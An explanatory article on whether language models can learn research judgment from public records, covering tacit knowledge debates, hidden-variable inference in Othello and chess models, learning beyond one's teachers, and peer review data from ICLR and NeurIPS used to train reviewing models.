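# Whether Public Research Records Teach Language Models Research Judgment

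## Research judgment and the records that might contain it

Research judgment is the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results well when no rule settles the choice. Many authors call it research taste or scientific taste. Researchers usually acquire it over years, from their own projects and more experienced colleagues. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text. People who study these models disagree about whether text can teach them research judgment.

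The answer matters for how much of science such programs could take over. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code and overseeing training, while research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next.

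### Three decisions in one project

Suppose a small team trains language models to solve mathematics problems, has a fixed amount of computing time for the year, and must first choose a research question. It could test a new training method that would probably add a point or two to a standard test score. Or it could investigate why the models fail far more often on long problems than on short ones, which nobody on the team can explain. The training method is the safer way to get a paper. Investigating the failures might explain a weakness that many systems share, or the answer might turn out to be trivial.

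The team has chosen the puzzle and now needs an experiment to distinguish between two explanations. The models may lose track of early steps, or long problems may simply be harder. Training a new model on longer texts would take three weeks, and higher scores would be consistent with both explanations. Padding easy problems with irrelevant sentences would take an afternoon, and if accuracy fell, length itself would be part of the cause.

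Four months later, the padding effect is small and disappears in two of five repeat runs. The team can move to a larger model, where the effect may be clearer, or stop and use the remaining computing time elsewhere. A statistician can calculate how uncertain the effect is, but the team has to use its judgment to decide whether the effect is worth another two months of work.

Researchers get feedback on some of these decisions much sooner than on others. The padding experiment succeeds or fails within a day, but the team may need a year to learn whether it picked a good problem. A single researcher therefore learns how only a few of the larger choices turn out, which is part of the appeal of a program that can read about other researchers' choices.

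Such choices leave marks in the public record. The public record is any openly available text or data left by research, including papers, reviews, citations, code repositories, discussion threads, and forum posts. A trace is a part of that record that reflects a research choice, whether or not it states the reason. If the team publishes, its paper is a trace of the choice of research problem, and the script that pads the problems is a trace of the choice of experiment. If the team gives up, the only trace may be a code repository that nobody updates.

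### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but do not, or cannot, put fully into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who gave the example in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) of a cyclist who knows how to ride but cannot explain how he keeps his balance. His best-known statement of the idea is "we can know more than we can tell". *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, from infed, connects this to his view of science, in which scientists explore by following hunches and informed guesses that they cannot always state formally.

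The sociologist Harry Collins later divided the concept. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, describes relational tacit knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason": people keep it secret, or it does not occur to them that a listener lacks it, and they could spell it out if they tried. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to the shared practices of a community, and nobody can spell it out "as far as we can foresee". (Bodily skills such as balance make up a separate, somatic kind.)

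### The dispute over text

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) traces the debate over whether machines can have tacit knowledge from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in 1972 to Budding (2025), who argues that language models can acquire it in a technical sense that concerns their internal structure. In the narrower dispute about research judgment, sceptics argue that researchers seldom write down the reasons for their choices, so a program that learns from writing cannot learn them.

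Collins and Thorne (2026) defend this view in detail in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. They draw on a survey in which Collins, who has spent about 45 years among gravitational wave physicists, sent a small group of them a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. The respondents recognised it as fringe work and ignored it, even though a physics professor had written it and one respondent praised its text, equations and figures. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the same few people kept citing one another, the paper's style seemed wrong, and researchers in the field had long since lost interest in attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn such criteria mostly by talking in small closed groups, and that language models do not take part in those conversations.

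Some of that list would show up in public data. For example, a program can count how often a circle of authors cite one another. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources alone, but they reply that such statistics would also rule out every radical idea, because a new idea begins with almost no written support. The physicists knew they risked "missing an unknown Einstein", and people in the field do listen to wild ideas from respected colleagues. The reply is strongest for ideas at the edge of a field and weaker for choices like the padding experiment, because many comparable experiments are already in print.

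They also give an example of practical knowledge that was written down late. Early builders of one type of pulsed gas laser worked from circuit diagrams and put a heavy capacitor on the bench, where it naturally seemed to go, and their lasers did not work. People who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the connecting lead short. They could do this without understanding why it helped. The explanation reached the written literature later. On their account, such knowledge does get written down, but new unwritten knowledge keeps forming at the frontier.

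In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, Georgescu and Narayanamurti argue that a model trained on the literature learns what worked, but little of why or how. They concede that researchers could record some of the missing knowledge, such as the reasons for a design choice. They also describe mathematics, where AI has had many recent successes, as one of the best documented disciplines. The forum post *reinforcement learning agency and taste* instead traces taste to an agent's control over its own exploration before feedback arrives. If that is right, fuller records would be of limited help.

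The opposing side argues that a model can infer experts' reasons from their choices. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) makes this case for experts in general, who struggle to articulate what they know but act on it. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) apply the argument to science in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. Individual peer reviewers barely agree with one another. Across 48 studies, their agreement averaged 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Yet journals combine thousands of these noisy judgments over decades and sort work into fairly stable tiers. Gong and colleagues use Collins's own concept to conclude that the publication record holds collective tacit knowledge that no single reviewer could articulate.

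Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They treat citations as a judgment that a research community makes over years by building on some work and passing over the rest. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) makes a related case for code. A paper may omit how its authors prepared their data, but comparing many groups' code can reveal the convention they all follow.

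Collins uses "collective tacit knowledge" to mean something that people have by taking part in a community, whereas Gong and colleagues use it to mean a regularity in the community's decisions, which a model might reproduce without taking part. *The Relic Condition* (2026) takes an intermediate position, that publications expose a scholar's unstated thresholds and habits of diagnosis but largely do not convey the feel of an institution or a seminar. The disagreement is partly testable for research judgment, because good judgment shows in good choices, and an experimenter can score choices without first deciding what the model understands.

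### How a model learns from a record

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next tokens more likely. The text includes papers and forum debates, so a pretrained model has already been trained on much of the public record, though only to predict how the text continues.

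Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Gong and colleagues reduced published articles to short pitches that gave only the research question and its theoretical framing. They gave each pitch one of four labels, from "exceptional" to "limited", based on the standing of the journal that published the article. For management research, they fine-tuned the model only on producing the right label, using 4,479 labeled pitches, a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining.

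In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers, and training adjusts it toward those that receive a higher reward. Tong and colleagues gave a model the titles and abstracts of two papers and had it reason in writing before naming the one with more citations. A correct pick received a reward of 1 and a wrong pick 0. The procedure sampled several answers to each question and made those that scored above the group's average more likely. Nobody graded the reasoning, so a correct pick received the full reward even if the reasoning behind it was unsound.

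Tests of this kind often report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model picks the item that the reference label prefers. Random guessing scores 50%. Tong and colleagues match the papers in each pair by field and date, so a model gains nothing by favouring older papers or busier fields. They also require the answer to stay the same when the two papers swap places, which lowers the score for random guessing to about 25%. Guessing would also score 25% on the four-label test of Gong and colleagues, but that test requires more than a comparison because the model must know where the boundaries between tiers lie in a field.

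### Three claims that the debate merges

People who say that models can or cannot learn judgment from records may be making any of three claims:

- The records contain information about good research choices.
- Training can extract that information.
- The resulting model can use it on new choices, before anyone knows the results.

Pretraining text can contain information that pretraining does not make usable. The text used for leading general models plausibly covers journals and their reputations, yet Gong and colleagues found that eleven such models averaged 31.1% on the management test, while models fine-tuned on the labels reached 55% to 59%. Fine-tuning made less difference when the task was to compare two pitches side by side. The general model GPT-4.1 chose correctly 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% after. It seems that the model could already rank work roughly and mainly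 lacked the field's cut-off points.

Likewise, even if research judgment can be extracted from the records, a model may not use it. A model may do well on papers from the years it trained on because it remembers which topics became popular, or remembers the papers themselves. Researchers therefore test on work from after the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data includes little or no text. Tong and colleagues trained on papers published through 2024 and included a test of 904 pairs from 2025. Gong and colleagues took all their test articles from after 30 June 2025, but they could not check what the commercial models had trained on.

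Even a clean test of this sort does not reproduce a decision made before the work begins. An abstract describes a finished project and usually reports its findings, whereas a team choosing between a training method and a puzzle has no abstract to read. Gong and colleagues came closer by removing methods and results from their pitches, but every pitch still derives from a project that somebody completed and a journal accepted.

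If a model that learned only from records picks well among untried projects, the records held the information it needed and training extracted it. Bad picks alone would not show that the records lacked this information, since training may have failed to extract it.

### Reception and outcome

A model learns to predict the labels in its training data, and the public record supplies two kinds, reception and outcome. Reception is how peers responded to a piece of work, as shown by review scores, acceptance, citations or votes. Outcome is what happened when someone tested the idea. If the team publishes its padding study, the outcome is whether accuracy fell on the padded problems, and whether it falls again when another group repeats the test. The reception might be two unenthusiastic reviews or a hundred citations. Peers can overlook a correct result or celebrate one that later fails to replicate.

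Gong and colleagues describe journal tier as a proxy for a field's evaluation and warn that models may inherit the field's bias toward incremental work. Tong and colleagues define taste itself in terms of reception. They define a paper's potential impact as the total citations it can expect after publication, and good judgment as picking the paper with the higher total. By that definition, a model has good taste if it correctly predicts which research will become fashionable. Gong and colleagues object that citations also reflect the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and that reviewers don't have citation counts when they decide.

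Expert opinion can serve as a label even before a project starts. Anthropic used it this way in TASTE, a benchmark of experienced AI safety researchers' preferences. TASTE scores a model by its agreement with the researchers and concentrates on cases where they agree with each other. Focusing on these cases removes much of the noise, but it cannot show whether the proposals the researchers preferred would have worked.

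Outcomes are an imperfect measure of judgment too. A single result is weak evidence of the quality of the choice behind it, because a sensible choice can fail and a careless one can succeed. Outcomes also exist only for ideas that somebody tried.

The main kinds of record differ in the choices they reflect and the label they offer. Two come from software work. A commit history is the log of changes to a program, and an issue thread is a public discussion of a fault or a proposal.

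| Record | Choice it reflects | Label it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews and author rebuttals | Which flaws matter, and which further experiment would answer a doubt | Reception |
| Citations and publication decisions | Which work to publish, and which to build on | Reception |
| Reported results | Which method to adopt or develop further | Outcome |
| Commit histories and code review | What to change, keep or undo in an experiment's code | Reception in reviewers' comments, outcome in test results |
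| Issue threads and forum debates | Which problem to pursue, which explanation to believe, when to drop a line of work | Mostly reception |

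## How models learn rules that no text states

Most research records show a choice without the reason for it. For example, a reviewer might ask for three more repeat runs without saying why the existing two seem too few. A model could still learn from such records, because taking into account unstated influences on a text helps to predict it.

### Prediction with a hidden cause

Statisticians call an unstated cause of this kind a hidden variable, and often write it as z. It might be a reviewer's standards, the position on a game board or the skill of a player. The probability of the next piece of text is a sum over the values that z could take:

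P(next | context) = sum over z of P(next | z, context) × P(z | context)

The first term on the right is how likely the continuation would be if z had a particular value. The second is how likely that value is, given the text so far.

Suppose half of reviewers care most about evidence and half care most about novelty. Requests for more evidence make up 60% of the first group's comments and 20% of the second group's. A model has to predict whether a reviewer will reject a paper that has an original idea and a single experimental run. Evidence-minded reviewers reject such papers 80% of the time, and novelty-minded reviewers reject them 30% of the time. Without any other information, the model's best prediction is a 55% chance of rejection (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3).

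Suppose the context includes two earlier comments by the same reviewer, both asking for more evidence. If the comments are independent for a given kind of reviewer, an evidence-minded reviewer would write both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and a novelty-minded one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The odds are therefore nine to one that this reviewer is evidence-minded, and the best prediction rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 75%.

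Training favours the second prediction because it penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to whatever came next. Reviewers with this history reject such a paper 75% of the time, so the average penalty is about 0.56 for a model that predicts 75% and about 0.65 for one that stays at 55%. No text states that there are two kinds of reviewer, but any model that learns the difference gets a lower penalty on average.

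In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie and Liang (2021) studied artificial documents that each follow one underlying concept, which a model has to infer to continue the document coherently. They proved that, under certain conditions, the same kind of inference lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model can also infer properties of a passage's likely author, including their beliefs and goals, and that these properties then influence the text it generates.

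The equation holds for any accurate predictor, however it works internally. In the example, a large enough table of past reviews would also give 75% without representing kinds of reviewer, but it would fail on a paper unlike any in the table. Researchers therefore looked inside models for the hidden variable, starting with board games, where they could work out its true value.

### Board positions and player skill

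In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opponent's discs it encloses. A list of moves records the squares played, in order, but not the resulting colours. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a black disc placed three moves ago may no longer be black.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million such lists. They made the games by choosing legal moves at random and gave the model neither the rules nor the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory could not explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when they left out of training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of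 all possible play.

They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to read the board from the model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to a prediction. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To find out whether the model used this information, they altered the activations until the probe read one square differently, then checked whether the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the model's list of legal moves contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. The method worked equally well on positions that no legal game can reach.

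Only a nonlinear probe succeeded, which was a weakness because a flexible probe might do some of the computing itself. Nanda and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, where they found that a simple linear probe also works. The model represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white.

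Random moves contain no strategy, so this model learned the rules of Othello and nothing about playing it well. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 112,000 games by human players, which are more like a record of research choices. That model did worse. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misread 9.4% of squares. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) cautions that this line of work shows a trained model acquiring a representation of the board that plays a role in its predictions, but does not demonstrate that the model can discover arbitrary new rules.

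Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there were too few human Othello games. He trained models on the plain text of 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. A linear probe on the larger model correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. When he deleted a piece from the model's internal board, 92% of its moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41% without the intervention.

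The players in human games also vary in skill, and a model that can tell a strong player from a weak one will predict the next move better. Karvonen trained a probe to separate weaker players, rated below 1550, from stronger ones, rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the trained model and 69.3% of the time on an untrained one. The model's training text contained moves but no ratings.

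He then raised and lowered the estimate of skill by changing the model's activations, using a list of numbers derived from that estimate. When the model played a chess program from positions reached by 20 random moves, adding the numbers raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves looked like the work of weak players, so the model continued as a weak player would. A model may likewise have learned how strong researchers choose and still make mediocre choices because the text in its prompt looks like mediocre work.

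### Hidden variables in general language models

The Othello and chess models were each trained on a single game, but Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the term P(z | context) in six openly available general models. They prompted the models with strings made up of two or three different letters, generated by 40 artificial processes, 30 of them newly designed. Each process moves at random among a few hidden states, and its state affects which letter comes next. Because they had built the processes, they could calculate the exact probability of each hidden state after every letter.

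At the best layer, linear probes on the activations explained 83% to 99% of the variation in these probabilities, depending on the process and the model. A high figure alone proves little, since probes can recover a good deal from an untrained network. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which studies small models of two interacting agents, probes reached at least 83% before any training. Balcells and colleagues' stronger evidence is that predictions became much worse when they replaced the part of the activations that held the probabilities with values for an unrelated state of belief.

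The models' predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle, even though the processes had been selected as ones the models predicted well. A reviewer's comments on a paper are far shorter than that. The comparison slightly understates what models can do, because these processes were new to them, whereas a model trained on many reviews has already learned something about what reviewers are like.

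In all of these experiments, the clues to the hidden variable were in the text the model was reading. The clues to a research field's standards are scattered over thousands of documents, and the model has to combine them during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do this. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between a known city and an unnamed one, such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed one. Each statement narrowed the possibilities slightly, and together they identified City 50337 as Paris.

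After training on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities, the model named the correct city 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the statements again. It could also use what it had inferred to answer other questions. When asked which food people commonly eat in the city, it gave the right answer 57% probability, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

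Other tasks in the same work were more like learning a reviewer's standards because the evidence was noisy. In one, a model trained on single coin flips had to learn whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, a difference that takes at least 122 flips to establish with 90% confidence. The models seldom stated the right figure, but those trained on the 80% coin assigned 80% a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did, consistently enough for Treutlein and colleagues to sort 22 of 24 models correctly. Models performed poorly when the hidden rule was a mixture of two functions and the text named neither. The researchers concluded that the ability exists but is unreliable, and they expected ordinary training text, with its many irrelevant documents, to be harder to learn from in some respects than their purpose-built datasets.

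Models can also learn a rule from examples of choices. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on two-way choices that followed a pattern, such as always taking the risky option. In some circumstances the models could then report the pattern, for example by describing themselves as risky. This is close to what the optimists need, which is for a model to infer a preference from decisions alone.

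The inferred cause can also be broader than the one the trainer had in mind. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts another result from Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act in general as though it came from that century. Those names fit "use old bird names" and "it is the 19th century" equally well, and research choices often fit several explanations too.

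### Materials that nobody had tested

The precedent closest to science also uses the simplest program. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, collected about 3.3 million abstracts and gave every word a vector, a list of 200 numbers. Training adjusted the vectors so that each word's numbers predicted the words that appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts, including chemical formulas, therefore end up with similar vectors.

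The researchers used the vectors to look for thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. Among the compounds in the abstracts, 7,663 had never appeared alongside a thermoelectric term but had a theoretical estimate of their power factor, one component of thermoelectric performance. The researchers ranked these compounds by how closely each one's vector matched the vector for "thermoelectric". The top ten had an average estimated power factor 3.6 times the average for all 7,663. A compound could match "thermoelectric" without appearing alongside it because both were associated with the same other words. For example, one compound tended to appear near "chalcogenide" and "band gap", and many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides with a band gap.

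In the best-known part of the work, a historical test, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained separate vectors on only the abstracts published before each of 18 cutoff years. Each time, they picked 50 untested compounds and checked whether researchers later studied them as thermoelectrics. On average, researchers were eight times as likely to study a picked compound within five years as a randomly chosen one. CuGaTe2 would have ranked in the top five in 2008, four years before its first report, and it turned out to be one of the best thermoelectrics then known.

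Part of the advantage comes from an easy rule, that nearly all thermoelectrics need a band gap. The picks were only three times as likely to be studied as random compounds that have one. The test also measures whether researchers studied a compound, not whether it worked. Two of the top five picks from the 2009 vectors were still unstudied a decade later. Both contain toxic or expensive elements, so a chemist would probably have passed over them.

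For 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the vectors' ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the measured power factors, compared with 0.31 for the theoretical estimates. Some of the abstracts may already have reported which of these materials were good, so this is weaker evidence than the historical test that the method can predict good materials. Anubhav Jain, who co-wrote the study, told Berkeley Lab that the method could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". The results support that claim only for choosing which compound to test next for a property that researchers already want.

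### How a model can exceed its teachers

A model that imitates researchers can choose better than they do if their mistakes differ. Suppose three chess players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time, and each makes a different mistake the other 60%. Averaged over the three players, the best move has a probability of 40% and each mistake has 20%. A model that plays moves in those proportions is no better than the players, but a model that always plays the most probable move finds the best one every time.

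Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with models trained on Lichess games between players rated below a ceiling. They varied the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable continuation. At a temperature of 1, a model samples moves in the proportions it has learned. They proved that a perfect imitator sampling this way cannot beat the best of its teachers, provided that each move is equally likely to have come from any teacher. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays its top move, which amounts to a majority vote among its teachers.

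With the temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, probably those where weak players blunder in different ways. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues think this is due to a lack of variety, because a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, and the same relationship does not hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. The stronger players' moves did vary less in the positions common enough to measure. They also stress that averaging removes errors and does not show that a model can find solutions a human expert could not have found.

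*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case, in which simulated experts wrote about an invented world. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right and made random errors on the rest, yet a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This works because the experts rarely make the same mistake. If 100 of them name the capital of an invented country, about 20 give the right city and the others are spread over many wrong ones. A reviewer who can only accept or reject a paper has just one possible wrong answer, so a majority helps only when reviewers are right more than half the time.

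If reviewers judge papers independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 reviewers is right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. Under these assumptions, low agreement between individual reviewers does not prevent a model from learning from a large number of them.

The assumption most likely to fail is that reviewers make errors independently. Suppose reviewers are right 70% of the time on half the papers, but a shared bias against an unfamiliar method makes them right only 40% of the time on the other half.

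| Reviewers voting | Right 60% of the time on every paper | Right 70% on half the papers, 40% on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 11 | 75% | 58% |
| 101 | 98% | 51% |

With 101 reviewers, the vote is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second. Adding reviewers helps at first and then does harm, because a large vote removes the chance variation that sometimes let a good paper with an unfamiliar method through. A model trained on these verdicts would learn the reviewers' bias along with their good sense, and would apply both more consistently than any one reviewer. It could not tell from the verdicts alone which half was wrong, since both halves show clear majorities.

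Abreu and colleagues accept that people often share misconceptions, but they describe a second way for a model to outperform every source. If people write more about the subjects they know well, the better-informed answer appears more often. Peer review partly meets this condition, since editors try to match reviewers to topics. Models may also learn which sources to trust. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which, after training on text that confirmed the reliable sources, models learned more from them than from unreliable ones. Neither mechanism helps where the best-informed people share the bias.

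### Research records compared with games

Hidden variables are easy to learn and check in game records partly because the moves of an Othello or chess game fully determine the board. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) recommends chess partly because the exact board state is known. Research records don't fully determine the reasons behind the work. Two teams can publish nearly the same experiment for different reasons, and their papers may not reveal which team had which reason.

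The failure is less serious than it might seem, because a model can learn that a reviewer is probably strict about evidence without being certain. Karvonen's model estimated players' skill even though their moves do not fully determine it either. The greater problem is that nobody has a list of reviewers' true standards to compare with a probe's output, whereas Li and colleagues could compare every square with the true board. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same lack of known answers in real-world reasoning problems, and addresses it by generating scenarios from programs whose hidden variables are known.

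Games are also plentiful, but so are research records. Science has millions of papers, enough for the materials result. However, learning research judgment depends on how many comparable choices the records contain, and that number can be small. Gong and colleagues had only a few thousand labelled pitches for management research, while an Othello model trained on about 112,000 human games learned an imprecise representation of the board. Their model had the advantage of pretraining, which the Othello model lacked.

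Game records are also complete. They contain every move by both players, including blunders and losing play, so a model learns from bad choices as well as good ones. Research records are much less complete, because a paper seldom mentions the experiments its authors dropped. Code histories and forum threads preserve more of the failures.

A chess game ends with a result, often within an hour, and the models of Zhang and colleagues had that result in their training text. Most research choices take far longer to prove right or wrong, except on narrow technical questions. The Othello model learned the rules without any results, so a model can learn what people do from their choices alone, but it needs results to learn where those people were wrong. In the example with the shared bias, only what later happened to the papers with the unfamiliar method could show that the majority had misjudged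 them.

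## Peer reviews and author rebuttals

Peer reviews differ from most research records because reviewers are expected to give reasons. A reviewer who asks for more repeat runs usually says what is in doubt, and the authors then answer. Most journals keep these exchanges private, but several machine learning conferences publish them on the website OpenReview. Anyone can download them, and researchers have used them to study reviewers and to train models to judge papers.

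### What a review thread contains

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 19,000 papers and 74,000 reviews from the 2024 and 2025 conferences. Three to five reviewers usually read each paper. Each reviewer summarises the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and asks the authors questions. Reviewers also score the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, state how confident they are, and give an overall rating of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10.

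Suppose the team with the padding experiment submits its study, and one reviewer gives it a 5, just below the usual borderline. The reviewer lists two weaknesses: the effect disappeared in two of five runs, and the team tested only one model. The reviewer also asks whether padding with irrelevant equations would have the same effect as padding with sentences. The weaknesses show what this reviewer counts as a flaw, and the question is an idea for another experiment. The rating shows how serious the reviewer considers the flaws together, but the reviewer doesn't say how much each one counted.

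The authors then have about two weeks to post a rebuttal. They run ten more repeats and report that the effect holds, but they decline to train a second model because it would take too long. Their reply shows which criticisms they thought were fair and had time to fix. If the reviewer raises the rating to 6, the new runs probably resolved the reviewer's first doubt. Finally, an area chair, a senior researcher responsible for the paper, writes a meta-review that weighs the reviewers' opinions, and the conference accepts or rejects the paper.

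OpenReview displays only the latest version of a review, so a revised rating overwrites the original. Kargaran and colleagues could study the changes because they had saved the ratings when the reviews first came out. Someone who downloads the threads later might see a rating of 6 and a list of weaknesses, with no direct sign that the reviewer first gave a 5.

### What changes a rating

After the rebuttal, 81% of ratings in 2024 and 75% in 2025 stayed the same. Nearly all the others went up, most often from 5 to 6. These small changes still matter, because ICLR accepts roughly 30% of submissions and nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttals dropped out of it afterwards.

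The best predictors of a change in a reviewer's rating were their first rating and the average rating from the other reviewers. Reviewers who first gave a low rating to a paper the others rated highly were the most likely to raise it. Ratings tended to rise when rebuttals backed a clarification with evidence, and to stay the same when they offered vague defences. However, a bare statement of agreement or disagreement was associated with increases almost as strongly as evidence was, and both estimates were imprecise. A model that learns from rating changes would therefore learn partly what convinces reviewers and partly how they conform to each other's ratings.

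Reviewers' ratings of the same paper moved 9% to 10% closer together during the discussion, and 41% to 48% closer for papers chosen for talks. Kargaran and colleagues had no comparison group of reviewers who could not see the other reviews, so they could not tell how much of this change came from social pressure and how much from good arguments. Either way, the final ratings are less independent than the first ones, so averaging them removes fewer errors. The first ratings would have been better training data, but they were overwritten.

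The written criticisms contain more information than the ratings, but it is hard to extract. Kargaran and colleagues had a language model sort each review's strengths and weaknesses into categories such as novelty, experiments and writing. They then tried to predict which of four rating groups the review belonged to. Using only the number of words in the two lists, they scored 0.43 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the four groups equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Adding the categories raised the score only to 0.49. The details of a complaint about the experiments seem to show how bad they were much better than the fact that a reviewer complained.

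### How much reviewers agree

Two reviewers who recommended papers at random would still agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average agreement of 0.17 across 48 studies, mentioned earlier, comes from *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, a meta-analysis by Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010). It is a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If two reviewers each recommended 30% of papers at random, they would agree on 58% of papers, both recommending 9% and both rejecting 49%. With a kappa of 0.17, they would agree on about 65%. If one recommended a paper, the other would recommend it 42% of the time, compared with 30% by chance.

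Conferences base each decision on several reviews, which should make decisions more consistent than individual reviews. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with a tenth of all submissions. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and estimate that about half the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviews again. These two figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of papers. Random decisions at that rate would conflict on 35%, so the committees' kappa was roughly 0.35, which is higher than the average for individual reviewers but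 still closer to chance than to full agreement.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, reanalyzed its data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They estimated that about half the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective, meaning specific to the individual reviewer. Scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. If that holds more widely, a model trained on reviews should learn more about what makes research bad than about what makes it excellent.

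Reviews are also incomplete. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) used language models to sort the review comments on 3,900 ICLR and NeurIPS papers into 23 categories. On average, a single reviewer covered 5.1 categories, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2. A reviewer who doesn't mention the choice of data may have approved of it or never thought about it. Scoring a model by its overlap with human reviews can therefore penalise it for finding a real flaw that the reviewers missed.

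Some reviewer comments are wrong. Deng and colleagues looked for criticisms that authors had explicitly disputed and used the meta-review to decide who was right. By this method, 76% of papers had received at least one mistaken criticism, usually because the reviewer had misunderstood or overlooked something in the paper. The figure is approximate, since a meta-review is short and its writer may not have checked every dispute. But relying on the thread is sensible, because the authors and the other reviewers are the people most likely to notice a reviewer's mistake.

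### Training a model to write reviews

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a small open model to write a review and give the paper a rating. The system works in three stages:

1. A separate model reads the paper, writes three questions about its novelty, methods and relation to earlier work, and searches a preprint archive for answers.
2. The reviewing model receives the paper and the search results. Fine-tuning on ICLR 2024 reviews, which include worked reasoning, teaches it the form of a review and a rough sense of the rating scale.
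3. Reinforcement learning then rewards the reviews it writes for about 17,900 other conference papers.

Half the reward in the third stage depends mainly on how close the model's rating is to the average human rating. This half is highest when the two match, falls along a bell curve as they move apart, and is reduced if the review lacks a required part. For the other half, a second language model compares the new review with a reference review derived from the human ones. This half is 1 if the second model picks the new review and 0 if it picks the reference.

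Both halves were necessary. When Zeng and colleagues rewarded only the rating and the format, the reviews were no better than after fine-tuning. Without the second stage, the model rated nearly every paper around 6, a safe guess when most papers score between 5 and 6.

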